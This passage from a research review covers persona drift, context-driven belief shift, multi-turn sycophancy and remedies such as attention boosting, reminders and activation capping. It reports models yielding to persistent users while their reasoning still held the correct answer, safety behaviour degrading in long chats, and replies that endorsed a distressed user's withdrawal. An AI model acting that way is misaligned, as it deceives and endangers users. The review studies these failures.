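Over 17 pairings, the two models closed an average of 23.6 percent of the distance between them. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano closed 68 percent, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash moved very slightly apart. The influence was often one-sided. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least towards its partners, about 27 percent of the way on average, and its partners began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Haiku tends to do. GPT-4.1 nano moved the most, 67 percent of the way, but it appeared in only one of the reported pairings, so other partners may not influence it as easily.

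A model's conversation partner explains only part of its movement. Every model moved further in directions unrelated to its partner's attractor than towards it, and some of that may be ordinary variation between runs. The vectors also mix style, vocabulary and content, so two debaters can end up close together because they have adopted the same polite phrases, even if neither has changed sides.

### How far the findings agree

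These studies all found that a model's character can change within a conversation, and that some models change much more than others. The results for model size are mixed, so size is a poor guide to which assistant will stay in character. Choi and colleagues found more drift in larger models, and the Cohere models in Ding and colleagues' comparison fit this pattern. But GPT-5-mini had a larger gap than GPT-5, and Haiku 4.5 had a larger gap than Sonnet 4.6, even though GPT-5-mini and Haiku 4.5 are the smaller models.

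The evidence that drift is gradual is also mixed. The debating models moved apart over many turns, and in 2024 Li and colleagues found a significant departure from instructions within eight rounds of conversation. But in the coding sessions, much of the change had happened by step 25, and BlenderBot's mistakes seemed scattered. "Drift" may be misleading for some of these results, because a persona that changes within the first few messages and then stays the same hasn't drifted in the ordinary sense.

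The type of conversation also complicates the comparison. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which tracked activations instead of judging answers, reports slight drift in conversations about coding and much more in those about therapy or philosophy. Ding and colleagues found clear changes after coding conversations, but the changes appeared in answers to personal questions. A model could write code like the usual assistant and show a change only when someone asks for its favourite language.

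The clearest similarity between these cases is that the persona moved towards text in the context. BlenderBot took on its partner's name or occupation, debating models picked up each other's habits, and models from other companies answered more freely after reading Claude's messages. One would expect this from models that continue patterns in their prompt, but these comparisons alone don't show that pattern continuation is the cause.

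### Two public cases

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Within weeks, researchers and journalists had got it to become "emotional", reveal internal information or get confused, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). Microsoft then limited conversations to five exchanges. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long sessions "can confuse the underlying chat model" and that most people found their answer within five exchanges. The company later raised the limit in steps, reaching 15 according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*.

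OpenAI described a more serious problem in August 2025, after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* quotes the company's statement that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". OpenAI's example was that ChatGPT might correctly recommend a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. A safeguard can fail this way while the assistant keeps its name, tone and manner, so the statement is stronger evidence of changes in behaviour over long conversations than of changes in persona. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates meant to help ChatGPT detect risks that emerge gradually.

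## How stated beliefs change as text accumulates

A model can keep its name and manner through a long conversation and still answer the same question differently at the end. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, call this a belief shift. They compare the answers to one question under two conditions:

p(answer | question) and p(answer | question, accumulated context)

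Geng and colleagues define a shift in stated belief as a difference between a model's answers before and after text accumulates. The definition includes changes made for good reasons as well as bad ones. They make the same comparison for actions, such as which button a model presses in software. They leave aside whether a model's activations meet the criteria for a belief.

### Three reasons for a changed answer

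Suppose an assistant tells a user that a museum is closed on Mondays. If the user pastes in a notice from the museum announcing Monday openings and the assistant changes its answer, it has updated reasonably. If the user only writes "No, you're wrong" three times and the assistant changes its answer, it has yielded to pressure. If the two have spent an hour working on a novel whose heroine visits museums on Mondays, and the answer changes although nobody has argued about opening hours, mere exposure to the text has changed it.

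A test for reasonable updating has to vary the quality of the reasons:

selectivity = P(change | good reason) − P(change | bad reason)

According to *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark called SycoBench-600 reports "correction selectivity" alongside how often models give in. A model scores zero on correction selectivity if it never changes its answer or if it changes it whenever anybody objects.

To test for yielding, researchers can keep the reasons the same and vary only how often the user insists. Repeating an objection adds hardly any evidence, so a model that keeps its answer after the first "you're wrong" but changes it after the fifth has yielded. To test for mere exposure, they can add text that has no bearing on the question and compare its effect with that of equally long text on another subject. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues use an even simpler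 design, repeating one assertion next to a fixed question and varying only the number of repetitions.

All these tests also need a condition in which the model answers the question again with nothing new in its context, because it picks its words partly at random. If it gives answer A with probability q each time, two independent answers differ with probability

2q(1 − q)

For q = 0.9 this is 18 percent, so a model would appear to have changed its beliefs on almost one question in five even if its probabilities hadn't changed.

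### Debates, persuasion and long books

In Geng and colleagues' experiment, a model answered a question, did a task that added text to its context, and then answered the same question again.

In some tasks, a second model tried to change the first one's position. The two either debated freely from opposing positions, or the second model spent ten rounds using one of five persuasion techniques, such as giving information or citing admired people who share the view. The questions were 30 requests that raise safety concerns and 30 moral dilemmas, each run three times. In one dilemma, a city has to decide whether to let street artists perform with loudspeakers and projections while a backlog holds up their permits.

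In the other tasks, the model either read one of 14 political texts, cut off at 80,000 words, or researched the text on the web. Nobody argued with the model during these tasks. Half of the texts leaned conservative, such as Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, and half leaned progressive, such as the first volume of Karl Marx's *Capital*. Before and after each task, the model chose whether to support or oppose 51 political proposals, including stricter gun control and a ban on TikTok.

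These are the percentages of stated beliefs that changed:

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 10.8 |

The persuasion column shows the results for giving information, the technique that worked best on GPT-5. With the other four techniques, GPT-5 changed 61 to 66 percent of its answers. Claude changed between 15.1 percent of its answers, when the other model invoked admired people, and 29.3 percent, when the other model appealed to empathy. Claude often refused the safety requests, and Geng and colleagues say this made it more likely to convince its partner that a request was harmful. So some of GPT-5's changes may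 have been towards caution, and the percentages don't separate these from changes away from it.

Geng and colleagues also measured changes in the models' actions. After a debate, GPT-5's choice of action changed in 40.6 percent of cases, less often than its stated beliefs, while Claude's changed in 40.0 percent, more often than its stated beliefs. When the team varied the persuasion from two to ten rounds, stated beliefs shifted early and then levelled off, but actions kept changing. Measuring only stated beliefs would therefore miss the later changes in actions.

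The measure of action is rough, though. In one political task, the model acted as an official at a border checkpoint and had to approve or deny a traveller with missing documents. A judge model counted a denial as support for stricter immigration controls, but an official who wants looser controls might also turn down an incomplete application.

#### No control for repetition

Geng and colleagues did not measure how often a model changes its answers when asked twice with no new text in between. Their significance tests for the effect of reading compare the share of changed answers with zero, which is the wrong baseline if some answers change just because the question is repeated.

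The chance that a repeated question gets a different answer, 2q(1 − q), can't exceed one half, so repetition alone is a poor explanation for GPT-5's 72.7 percent after persuasion. The 54.7 percent after debate is only just above that limit. The limit may not hold here, because the team chose questions on which the models disagreed. This favours borderline cases, and if a model's first answer was unusual for it, its second may return to normal without any debate. The conversations probably did change some of GPT-5's answers, but we can't tell from these figures how many. The 24 to 27 percent for Claude and GPT-OSS could be mostly repetition, since a model that gives its preferred answer 86 percent of the time would change its answer 24 percent of the time by chance.

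For reading, the team's detailed results partly make up for the missing control, because repetition alone should change answers at about the same rate whichever book the model has read. GPT-5 changed one answer in 51 after reading Burke or John Rawls, and none after several of the research tasks. Repetition therefore explains little of the 31.4 percent it changed after *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, a conservative policy programme. Grok 4 changed 51.0 percent of its answers after reading Roger Scruton's *Conservatism*, but only 10.8 percent after research, which is a rough upper limit on its baseline. This reasoning can't fully replace a control, because it would fail if the added text made answers steadier than they are with an empty context. GPT-5's average for reading is also doubtful, because Geng and colleagues give it as 13.5 percent but their figures for the 14 texts average 10.4.

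After the progressive texts, Grok 4 changed 14 to 28 percent of its yes-or-no answers. The net shift was 15.2 percentage points towards progressive positions, which random changes would be unlikely to produce. On a second measure, a rating of each proposal from 0 to 100, Grok's average moved by about one point or less. This small change doesn't rule out a real shift, because the team counted movement away from a model's first position as positive and movement further towards it as negative, so the two can cancel out. After the conservative texts, Grok's ratings moved by 10 to 56 points. The models had started out mostly progressive, so they had more room to move towards conservative positions.

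#### Arguments or exposure?

Grok changed 15.7 percent of its answers after reading *The Prince*, which doesn't mention vaccines or TikTok. To test whether models respond to arguments about the question itself, Geng and colleagues replaced the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic with "[redacted content]". On ten topics and three conservative texts, Grok changed about 90 percent of its answers with the full text and 83 to 90 percent with up to 200 of these sentences redacted.

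The team concluded that the general framing of a text matters more than specific information about the topic. But when the context contained only the most relevant sentences, Grok still changed 77 to 90 percent of its answers. Relevant passages were therefore enough to produce most of the effect, although they weren't necessary for it. DeepSeek V3.1 changed too few answers in this test to help determine whether framing or specific information matters more.

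The reading task also involved writing. The model was prompted to summarise the parts of the book that "fully capture the spirit of the document", so it had just written a sympathetic summary when it was asked the questions.

AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), the research team's own account of its work, describes Grok 4 as "trained on" 80,000 words of conservative philosophy. But in the experiment, the words were only in the model's context, and its weights did not change.

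### Giving in to a persistent user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, including Askell, published an early study of it in 2023. According to the summary in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), they found that sycophancy is a general property of assistants trained on human feedback, partly because the people whose preferences guide the training sometimes favour an agreeable answer over a correct one.

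The same survey of earlier work describes an experiment where models reversed about 46 percent of their answers after being asked "Are you sure?", and accuracy fell by 17 percent on average. The question gives no reason to change an answer, so the experiment comes close to testing the effect of pressure alone. Since accuracy fell by much less than 46 percent, some reversals must have corrected a mistake or replaced one wrong answer with another.

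Later benchmarks extended such tests to several exchanges. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) found that models gave in after one challenge and did worse over further turns. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) used 500 five-turn prompts to measure how soon a model adopts the user's view and how many times it switches.

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, went up to 25 turns. They had Claude Sonnet 5 play a user who is wrong, never concedes and brings a new argument each time. In 100 of the conversations, the user's opening question contained a factual error, and in another 100 it contained a stereotype about a group of people. A judge model scored every reply from 4, for firmly holding the correct position, to 0, for asserting the user's claim as a general truth. Tang and colleagues call a score of 0 a collapse, and it ends the conversation. These are the percentages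 of conversations that had ended in this way:

| Model | Factual error, turn 5 | Factual error, turn 25 | Stereotype, turn 5 | Stereotype, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

The figures for factual errors include the 2 to 8 percent of questions that the models got wrong before any pressure. Even without those, the error rates are too high to dismiss, and they show that a five-turn test misses many failures.

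These totals can only rise, because a conversation stays in the count after it ends, so they don't show that models wear down steadily. The rate among conversations still going is more informative. On factual errors, Claude Sonnet 5 gave in during 34 percent of these conversations between turns 6 and 10, 21 percent between turns 11 and 15, and 7 percent in each of the last two periods. Either the remaining answers were the ones it held most firmly, or it became more settled after defending them many times.

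Small scoring errors also add up over 25 turns. If the judge wrongly recorded a collapse in 1 percent of replies, about 22 percent of steady conversations would be marked as collapsed by the end. In a sample of 100 replies, half of which the judge had scored as collapses, a human reader agreed with the judge on 88. The judge was Claude Sonnet 5, which also played the user and was one of the models tested. The results also depend on the simulated user's skill. DeepSeek gave in on 50 percent of factual errors by turn 5 against this user, but on 20 percent when the challenges came from a fixed script.

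#### What the reasoning still contained

One question was based on the false premise that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly answered that the sensors detect metal, and it maintained this answer until turn 12, when it agreed with the user. Its intermediate reasoning had described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply did not contain one.

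Tang and colleagues could read the reasoning of three commercial models. When these models gave in on factual errors, their reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 83 percent of cases. If the written reasoning reflects how a model reached its reply, most of these models' changes in stated belief were concessions to the user, made without being persuaded and while the information behind the earlier answer was still there.

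The model took a weaker position after 44.3 percent of emotional appeals, compared with 20.0 percent of faulty arguments and 21.6 percent of plain disagreements. We would expect this pattern if the model were yielding to pressure rather than updating on evidence, because a user's distress is not evidence about traffic lights. But the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have turned to emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening.

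More turns don't always make a model more sycophantic. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text. On every dataset except PathVQA, their reasoning was less sycophantic when pressure was spread over several turns than when it came in a single message. How much sycophancy grows with length therefore depends on the task and on how the user applies pressure.

### Holding on to a wrong assumption

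A model can also fail by changing too little. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took tasks with complete instructions and had a simulated user reveal the instructions piece by piece. In one task, Jay wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour. The user doesn't mention until the last piece that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

A model that answers before receiving the last piece of the problem, that some snowballs melt, will give three hours. With that information, it should calculate that Jay gains only 20 − 8 = 12 snowballs an hour and needs five hours. Laban and colleagues found that models often build on parts of their first attempt instead.

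The researchers tested 15 models on six types of task, including programming, database queries and arithmetic, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. On average, performance fell from about 90 percent with complete instructions to 65 percent when the instructions came in pieces. It fell even when a task was split across only two messages. Elsewhere the paper gives the average relative loss as 39 percent or 35 percent, so it is clearer that performance dropped than by how much.

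This study has the kind of control that Geng and colleagues' experiment lacks. When the models received all the pieces in one message, they did 95.1 percent as well as with the original instructions. The wording of the pieces therefore explains little of the loss, most of which must come from spreading them over a conversation. The models could often still solve the tasks. Their scores in the best tenth of runs fell by 16 percent, while the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points.

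Models scored lowest when they answered early in the conversation. In programming and arithmetic, they averaged 30.9 when they first attempted a solution in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. The experiment didn't control when models first answered, so some of the gap may come from differences between the tasks. But the models' later attempts also grew longer, and even correct programs were 27 percent longer than those written from complete instructions. The added length fits the explanation that models keep old assumptions instead of starting again.

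Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the problem to a misunderstanding between user and model rather than a lack of ability. A user who begins with half a request may expect questions, while the model answers as if the request were complete. This explanation is compatible with Laban and colleagues' results, since the best runs stayed fairly good. It places the mistake earlier, at the point where the model either answers or asks for more information.

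Tang and colleagues' models gave up correct answers too easily, while Laban and colleagues' models kept wrong ones too long. This may be because the user openly contradicts the model in the *SPINE* conversations but not in the snowball conversation, where the model has to infer from the melting that three hours is wrong. A model that responds strongly to open disagreement and weakly to implied corrections would fail both tests. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* describes a related 2025 finding that models are overconfident in their first answer but overreact when someone contradicts it.

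### Why a fixed answer isn't always better

An assistant that kept saying "three hours" after being told about the melting would be consistent within its context but wrong. A benchmark that rewards only unchanged answers would score it higher than an assistant that corrects itself.

Selectivity is a better guide, but it isn't enough on its own. Suppose one model changes its answer after 90 percent of good reasons and 80 percent of bad ones, and another after 30 percent of good reasons and 5 percent of bad ones. The second is better at telling good reasons from bad, with a selectivity of 25 points against 10, but it ignores most valid corrections. A useful comparison has to report both rates as well as the difference.

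Even then, a model may reject a valid correction because it can't follow the reasoning, not because it is stubborn. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues similarly point out in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* that tests using questions with known answers mix up consistency with the ability to solve the task.

Moral and political questions usually have no agreed answer to check against. A model that becomes less supportive of raising taxes after reading Scruton may be responding to a good argument, as people sometimes do when a book changes their politics. A change on half of 51 questions after one book is harder to defend, especially when it can happen with most of the relevant sentences missing from the text.

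Changing the order in which a model reads the same texts could test whether it weighs their arguments or takes on the outlook of whatever it read last. Its context contains the same arguments whether it reads Scruton or Marx first, so a model that weighs them should give roughly the same answers in either order, whereas the answers of a model that takes on the last text's outlook should differ. Geng and colleagues measured answers after one text at a time, so their results don't show which of these happens.

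## What causes drift and what reduces it

Researchers have proposed several causes of persona drift. As a conversation grows, a model may attend less to its instructions. Its default persona may be only loosely fixed. The software around it may drop the instructions from the context, or the conversation may accumulate evidence that a different persona is speaking. Each of these suggests a remedy, but a remedy that works doesn't prove the cause, because it may reduce drift without reversing what produced it.

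### Fading attention to the system prompt

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how long a chatbot keeps following its system prompt in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a model talk to each other for eight rounds, each with a system prompt the other could not see. For example, one might be told to always be joyful and the other to reply only in French. At each round, the team replaced the first chatbot's message with a test question, such as what a tourist should do in London, and a short program estimated how likely the second chatbot's answer was to be in French. Because programs scored the answers, the results don't depend on a judge model's ratings.

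In 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own system prompt less and less as each one went on. It gradually began to follow its partner's system prompt, which it could know only from the partner's messages. GPT-3.5 also drifted. The benchmark's 100 system prompts specified characters, languages, answer formats, multiple-choice responses and facts to remember, so this is evidence about instructions in general, not only personas.

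Li and colleagues suspected that attention was responsible. For each new token, they added up the attention shares of all the tokens in the system prompt:

π = sum of aᵢ over the tokens i of the system prompt

π, the share of attention on the system prompt, stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. If a head spread its attention evenly, π would fall smoothly as the text grew. A 100-token system prompt would get 10 percent of the attention after 1,000 tokens and 5 percent after 2,000. The length of the text therefore can't explain the pattern by itself, and the partner's messages seem to matter more than the model's own.

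The team offered a geometric explanation for this. In a simplified transformer, the vectors of the model's own tokens stay within the narrow range of directions that the system prompt's vectors cover. The vectors of a user's tokens can point in other directions, which widens the range, so the system prompt's vectors cover a smaller share of it.

The measurement comes from 12 conversations and one attention head in LLaMA2-7B, a smaller model than the one in the drift experiment. Li and colleagues acknowledged that it shows only that falling attention and drift occur together, and called the causal link a hypothesis.

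#### Giving the system prompt more attention

Their correction, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other shares to make room:

a′ᵢ = aᵢ · πᵏ / π for tokens in the system prompt

a′ᵢ = aᵢ · (1 − πᵏ) / (1 − π) for all other tokens

With k = 0.5, a share of 10 percent becomes about 32 percent. The method needs no further training, but it requires access to the network's internal calculations.

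Split-softmax also makes the model worse at other things. The team measured this by putting questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, into the middle of the conversations. The more strongly split-softmax favoured the system prompt, the lower the model's accuracy on MMLU. The same was true of two alternatives: repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, and classifier-free guidance, which computes the prediction with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference.

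When the methods lost similar amounts of accuracy, split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its instructions overall as the alternatives did. Guidance worked very well in the first round but poorly later. Repetition did worse than split-softmax at the beginning and better in later turns, but it used a good deal of the context window. The comparison covered only five system prompts, combined into 20 pairs, so the ranking is uncertain.

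The experiment is a weak test of the proposed cause, because extra attention to an instruction should make a model follow it more closely no matter what had weakened its effect. A better test, which Li and colleagues didn't run, would hold π at its first-round level and check whether drift disappears.

A later method, InstaBoost, adds a constant b to the scores of the instruction's tokens before the network converts them into shares. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it matched or beat prompting and earlier kinds of steering across 15 tasks. For a single head, the constant changes the instruction's share to

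π′ = π · eᵇ / (π · eᵇ + 1 − π)

The two formulas differ most for heads that hardly attend to the system prompt. If we set both methods to raise the prompt's share of a head's attention from 10 percent to 32 percent, split-softmax would raise a 1 percent share to 10 percent, but InstaBoost would raise it to only 4 percent. This may be one reason why InstaBoost is less prone to focus too much on the instruction, a fault that the paper attributes to earlier attention methods.

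A constant that is too large still suppresses other text the model needs. If Marta, the strict Latin tutor, attended only to her system prompt, she would stay strict but forget that her student's exam is on Friday.

#### How well models use distant text

A model with a million-token context window may still make poor use of the text at the beginning. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* describes a 2026 study by Robinette and colleagues, who found that models of several architectures complied less with instructions as conversations grew longer. Repeating, teaching or summarising the instructions improved compliance, as did changing the attention mechanism. The largest improvement was 79 percent, which is a poor guide to what a typical user would gain.

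The review also cites Patel and colleagues (2026), who argue that attention in transformers lacks "executive control", the ability to focus harder on a task as distractions increase. If they are right, a larger context window could make the problem worse, because it lets in more distracting text.

Distance can't explain every failure to use earlier text, though. Laban and colleagues found that models did worse when a task was merely split across two messages.

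### When to remind a model, and of what

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues compared different reminders. They had four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B) play a student with moderate or severe symptoms of ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder) who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, half of them by the student. After every four turns, the same four models rated the latest part of the conversation on 18 symptoms, for a total between 0 and 54.

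The first kind of reminder repeated the whole persona description. The second told the model in two sentences to remember the persona in its system prompt. For the third, a separate model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote an instruction about the symptoms that had become too weak or too strong. A fixed schedule gave three reminders per conversation, while an adaptive one gave a reminder whenever the total had moved more than about four points from its first value. Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply.

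| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | Adaptive | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona | Adaptive | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction | Adaptive | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column covers only the period after the second rating, when reminders could start to take effect. All of the reminders slowed the decline without stopping it.

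Waiting for drift before giving a reminder brought no clear overall benefit. The adaptive schedule also typically used more reminders, giving five short ones or four long ones, compared with three on the fixed schedule. A higher threshold for drift might have reduced the number. The team also points out that an adaptive reminder can come only after the persona has changed.

Repeating the whole persona worked somewhat better than the two-sentence reminder, but the difference was not statistically significant for either moderate or severe symptoms alone. The specific instruction did far better than both, with a median of only three reminders. The models seem to have needed help applying the persona to the current situation, not only a reminder of its description.

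The true effect may be smaller than 87 percent. The model writing the instruction saw scores on the same 18 symptoms that the judges later rated, so it could tailor the instruction to those symptoms. The method also combined several advantages, including a second model and a fresh review of the conversation. Leins and colleagues call this result exploratory and didn't test specific instructions on a fixed schedule.

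The target was the behaviour in the first four turns, so a reminder could preserve a bad portrayal as easily as a good one. The study did not include conversations with real students for comparison. A person with ADHD might also show fewer symptoms after half an hour of answering a friend's questions, and some of the measured drift may be a natural change of subject.

With the full persona, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points over intervals that contained a reminder and fell by 5.2 over the others, although the second figure includes the early decline before any reminders. The short-lived effect is unsurprising because the reminder was gone after one reply. By contrast, the anchor that Ding and colleagues inserted into coding sessions still affected answers 20 exchanges later in one of their tests.

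### A loosely fixed default persona

An assistant can drift even when it has no system prompt. Ko and Geiping cite a 2025 essay in which nostalgebraist, the blogger who had criticised the GPT-3 paper, argues that post-training never fully defines the assistant. On this view, the assistant is an incomplete fictional character, and the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training text.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues looked for this character in the activations of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to answer the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. They then computed vectors for the roles by averaging the activations over the answers that a judge model rated as in character.

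The direction in which these vectors differed most was very similar across the three models. At one end were roles such as evaluator and consultant, and at the other were bards, ghosts and similar figures. The default assistant lay close to the consultants. The team then defined the Assistant Axis as

v = average activation of the default assistant − average of the role vectors

Steering along this axis changed how the models described themselves. When a prompt told Qwen to be an economist, it still introduced itself as a language model developed at Alibaba without steering, but claimed to have been born in São Paulo when steered away from the assistant end. When the team steered two base models towards the assistant end, the models described themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. This supports Marks and colleagues' view that post-training selects and refines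 a character the base model could already write.

#### Which conversations move the persona

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models being tested stayed near the assistant end when the users wanted help with code or writing, but moved much further away when the users discussed emotional problems, as in therapy, or talked philosophically about AI and its self-awareness. This happened in all three models tested, whichever of the three other models played the user.

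The latest message had the most influence on where the next reply fell on the axis. A statistical model given only that message's text could explain 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the reply's position, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous reply. The assistant stayed in place when users asked for a checklist or a technical explanation. It moved away when they recounted painful experiences or demanded that it describe what being an AI feels like.

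Part of the apparent drift may come from users whose messages become more emotional or insistent during a conversation. The model would then respond to each message much as it would have earlier, and the persona could return when the subject changed. But the analysis can't fully separate the effect of a message from the effect of the conversation before it, because what a user writes depends on what the model has already said.

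#### Limiting movement along the axis

The remedy tested in the paper, activation capping, leaves a model alone until its activations move too far from the assistant. At each chosen layer, it computes

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

where h is the token's vector, v the axis scaled to length one, and τ the lowest permitted position. If h·v is 7 and τ is 5, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If h·v is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and moves the vector back to 5. Ordinary steering would add the same amount in both cases.

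Lu and colleagues set τ at roughly the default assistant's usual position and capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They then replayed the user messages from conversations that had gone wrong. In one, a user became convinced they had discovered a new kind of mind in Qwen and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen had originally told the user that they were not losing touch with reality, but with capping it was more cautious and did not encourage the belief. In another, a distressed user withdrew from other people and spoke of leaving the world behind. Llama had originally endorsed this, but with capping it recognised the signs of serious distress and suggested contact with others.

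These are individual cases, so we can't tell from them how often capping prevents a harmful reply in ordinary conversations. The users' messages were also replayed from the original conversations, although the team found that this didn't greatly disrupt the exchange. The replies moved along the axis as the conversations became harmful, and limiting that movement made them safer. Together, these results are better evidence that the movement contributes to harmful replies than either would be alone. But the assistant's end of the axis also carries a general tendency to give harmless answers, so strengthening it might make replies safer regardless of what had gone wrong.

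Capping hardly changed the model's scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and a few scores improved slightly. But the team chose its settings partly for how well they preserved performance on these tests, so the results are somewhat biased in capping's favor. None of the four tests measures whether the model can still write convincingly in someone else's voice, which is the ability this kind of cap would likely restrict.

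It's also unclear how much of the axis is specific to the assistant. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction only as a measuring scale and doesn't treat it as the unique direction of the assistant persona. The paper identifies internal features that are nearly inactive when a model writes as the assistant, more active in role play and most active in stories. The difference between the assistant and a role may therefore partly reflect whether the model is answering a question or telling a story.

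Lu and colleagues studied three models, all of moderate size, which answered without written reasoning. They also acknowledge that a single direction probably misses some of what makes up the assistant.

### The agent that stopped being Paul

A persona can also disappear because its description is no longer in the system prompt. Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated such a case in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*. "Paul" was a personal agent that ran continuously on Claude Opus 4.5 and exchanged messages with its user on Discord. The software periodically sent it a "heartbeat", an automatic message asking it to check whether anything needed doing. In February 2026, after a series of heartbeats, the agent answered a greeting by treating Paul as someone else and claimed that it couldn't send messages on Discord.

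Fraile Navarro first thought that the repeated heartbeats had displaced the persona. He recreated the situation, keeping the persona in the system prompt throughout, and the agent never failed in 46 attempts, including an exact replay of the original conversation.

The real cause was that the software added Paul's description to the system prompt when a session began, but not when it resumed. In a test of the same software, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 on the second turn, while the conversation history stayed in the context.

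Fraile Navarro then deliberately varied when the software supplied the persona. When the software supplied it only at the start, 37 of 40 sessions with heartbeats failed in at least one way, such as denying access to Discord or referring to Paul as another person. When the software supplied it at every turn, none of 20 sessions failed. All ten sessions with only one heartbeat failed, so sessions with fifteen could not have a higher failure rate.

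The agent didn't always lose the Paul persona when it lost the description. It kept the persona in all 20 sessions without the description if it had just talked with a person and the conversation contained many details about Paul. After the description was restored, an agent that had referred to Paul in the third person spoke as Paul again on the next turn in five out of five conversations.

#### Knowing about Paul and speaking as Paul

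Fraile Navarro distinguishes a represented identity from an enacted one. Paul is represented if information about him is available in the conversation, and enacted if the model means Paul when it writes "I". The failed agents could still talk about Paul, so they hadn't lost the information. Fraile Navarro didn't examine the agents' activations, and "represented" here doesn't refer to a pattern anyone has found inside the network.

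An agent can seem to recover without doing so. When the user contradicted the confused agent, it returned to normal conversation in 13 of 37 cases. Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that had returned to normal conversation in this way, "who am I talking to right now?" Only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that still had the description. He had revised the scoring after the human and model scorers disagreed, but the original scoring gave a similar contrast of 0 in 18 and 15 in 17.

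In another test, the user's greeting left out Paul's name. All ten agents without the description said they were Claude when asked directly. None of them seemed confused, so a user who never asked would not have noticed the change.

This study has one author and covers one model in one kind of software. Unlike the human conversation, the heartbeats were automatic and contained little about Paul, and either difference could explain why they failed to preserve him. The shortened system prompt still held the software's own instructions, so perhaps the agent was following those.

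Whether this was drift is also debatable. To the user it looked like one continuous conversation, but somebody or some program had replaced the system prompt at the beginning of the context, as between the prompts for Sarah and Bob. The failure was therefore closer to inconsistency across contexts, which makes the remedy simple. The makers of OpenClaw, the agent software on which Paul's was based, later made it supply the persona at every turn by default.

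### Does the conversation count as evidence?

In the log-odds model of Bigelow and colleagues, text in the context is evidence about the speaker, and enough of it can overcome a strong prior. This could explain drift without assuming any loss of attention, but the model fits some of the results much better than others.

This account fits the Paul example well. The description in the system prompt was strong evidence for Paul, so removing it should cause a sudden change, and restoring it should reverse the change. A conversation full of details about Paul is also evidence and could replace the description for a while. The account also predicts that a reminder will lose most of its effect once the software deletes it, as in the ADHD study, because only the reply it produced then remains as evidence.

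The drift in Li and colleagues' conversations is harder to explain. After a chatbot has answered in French five times, the conversation contains five pieces of evidence that it speaks French. If its own replies counted most, it should become more reliable with every round, but it becomes less reliable. The account can explain this only if the partner's English messages also count as evidence about how the chatbot writes. That may be true, since the chatbot began to adopt its partner's instructions, but then the model is confusing the two speakers, and the equation has no term for this.

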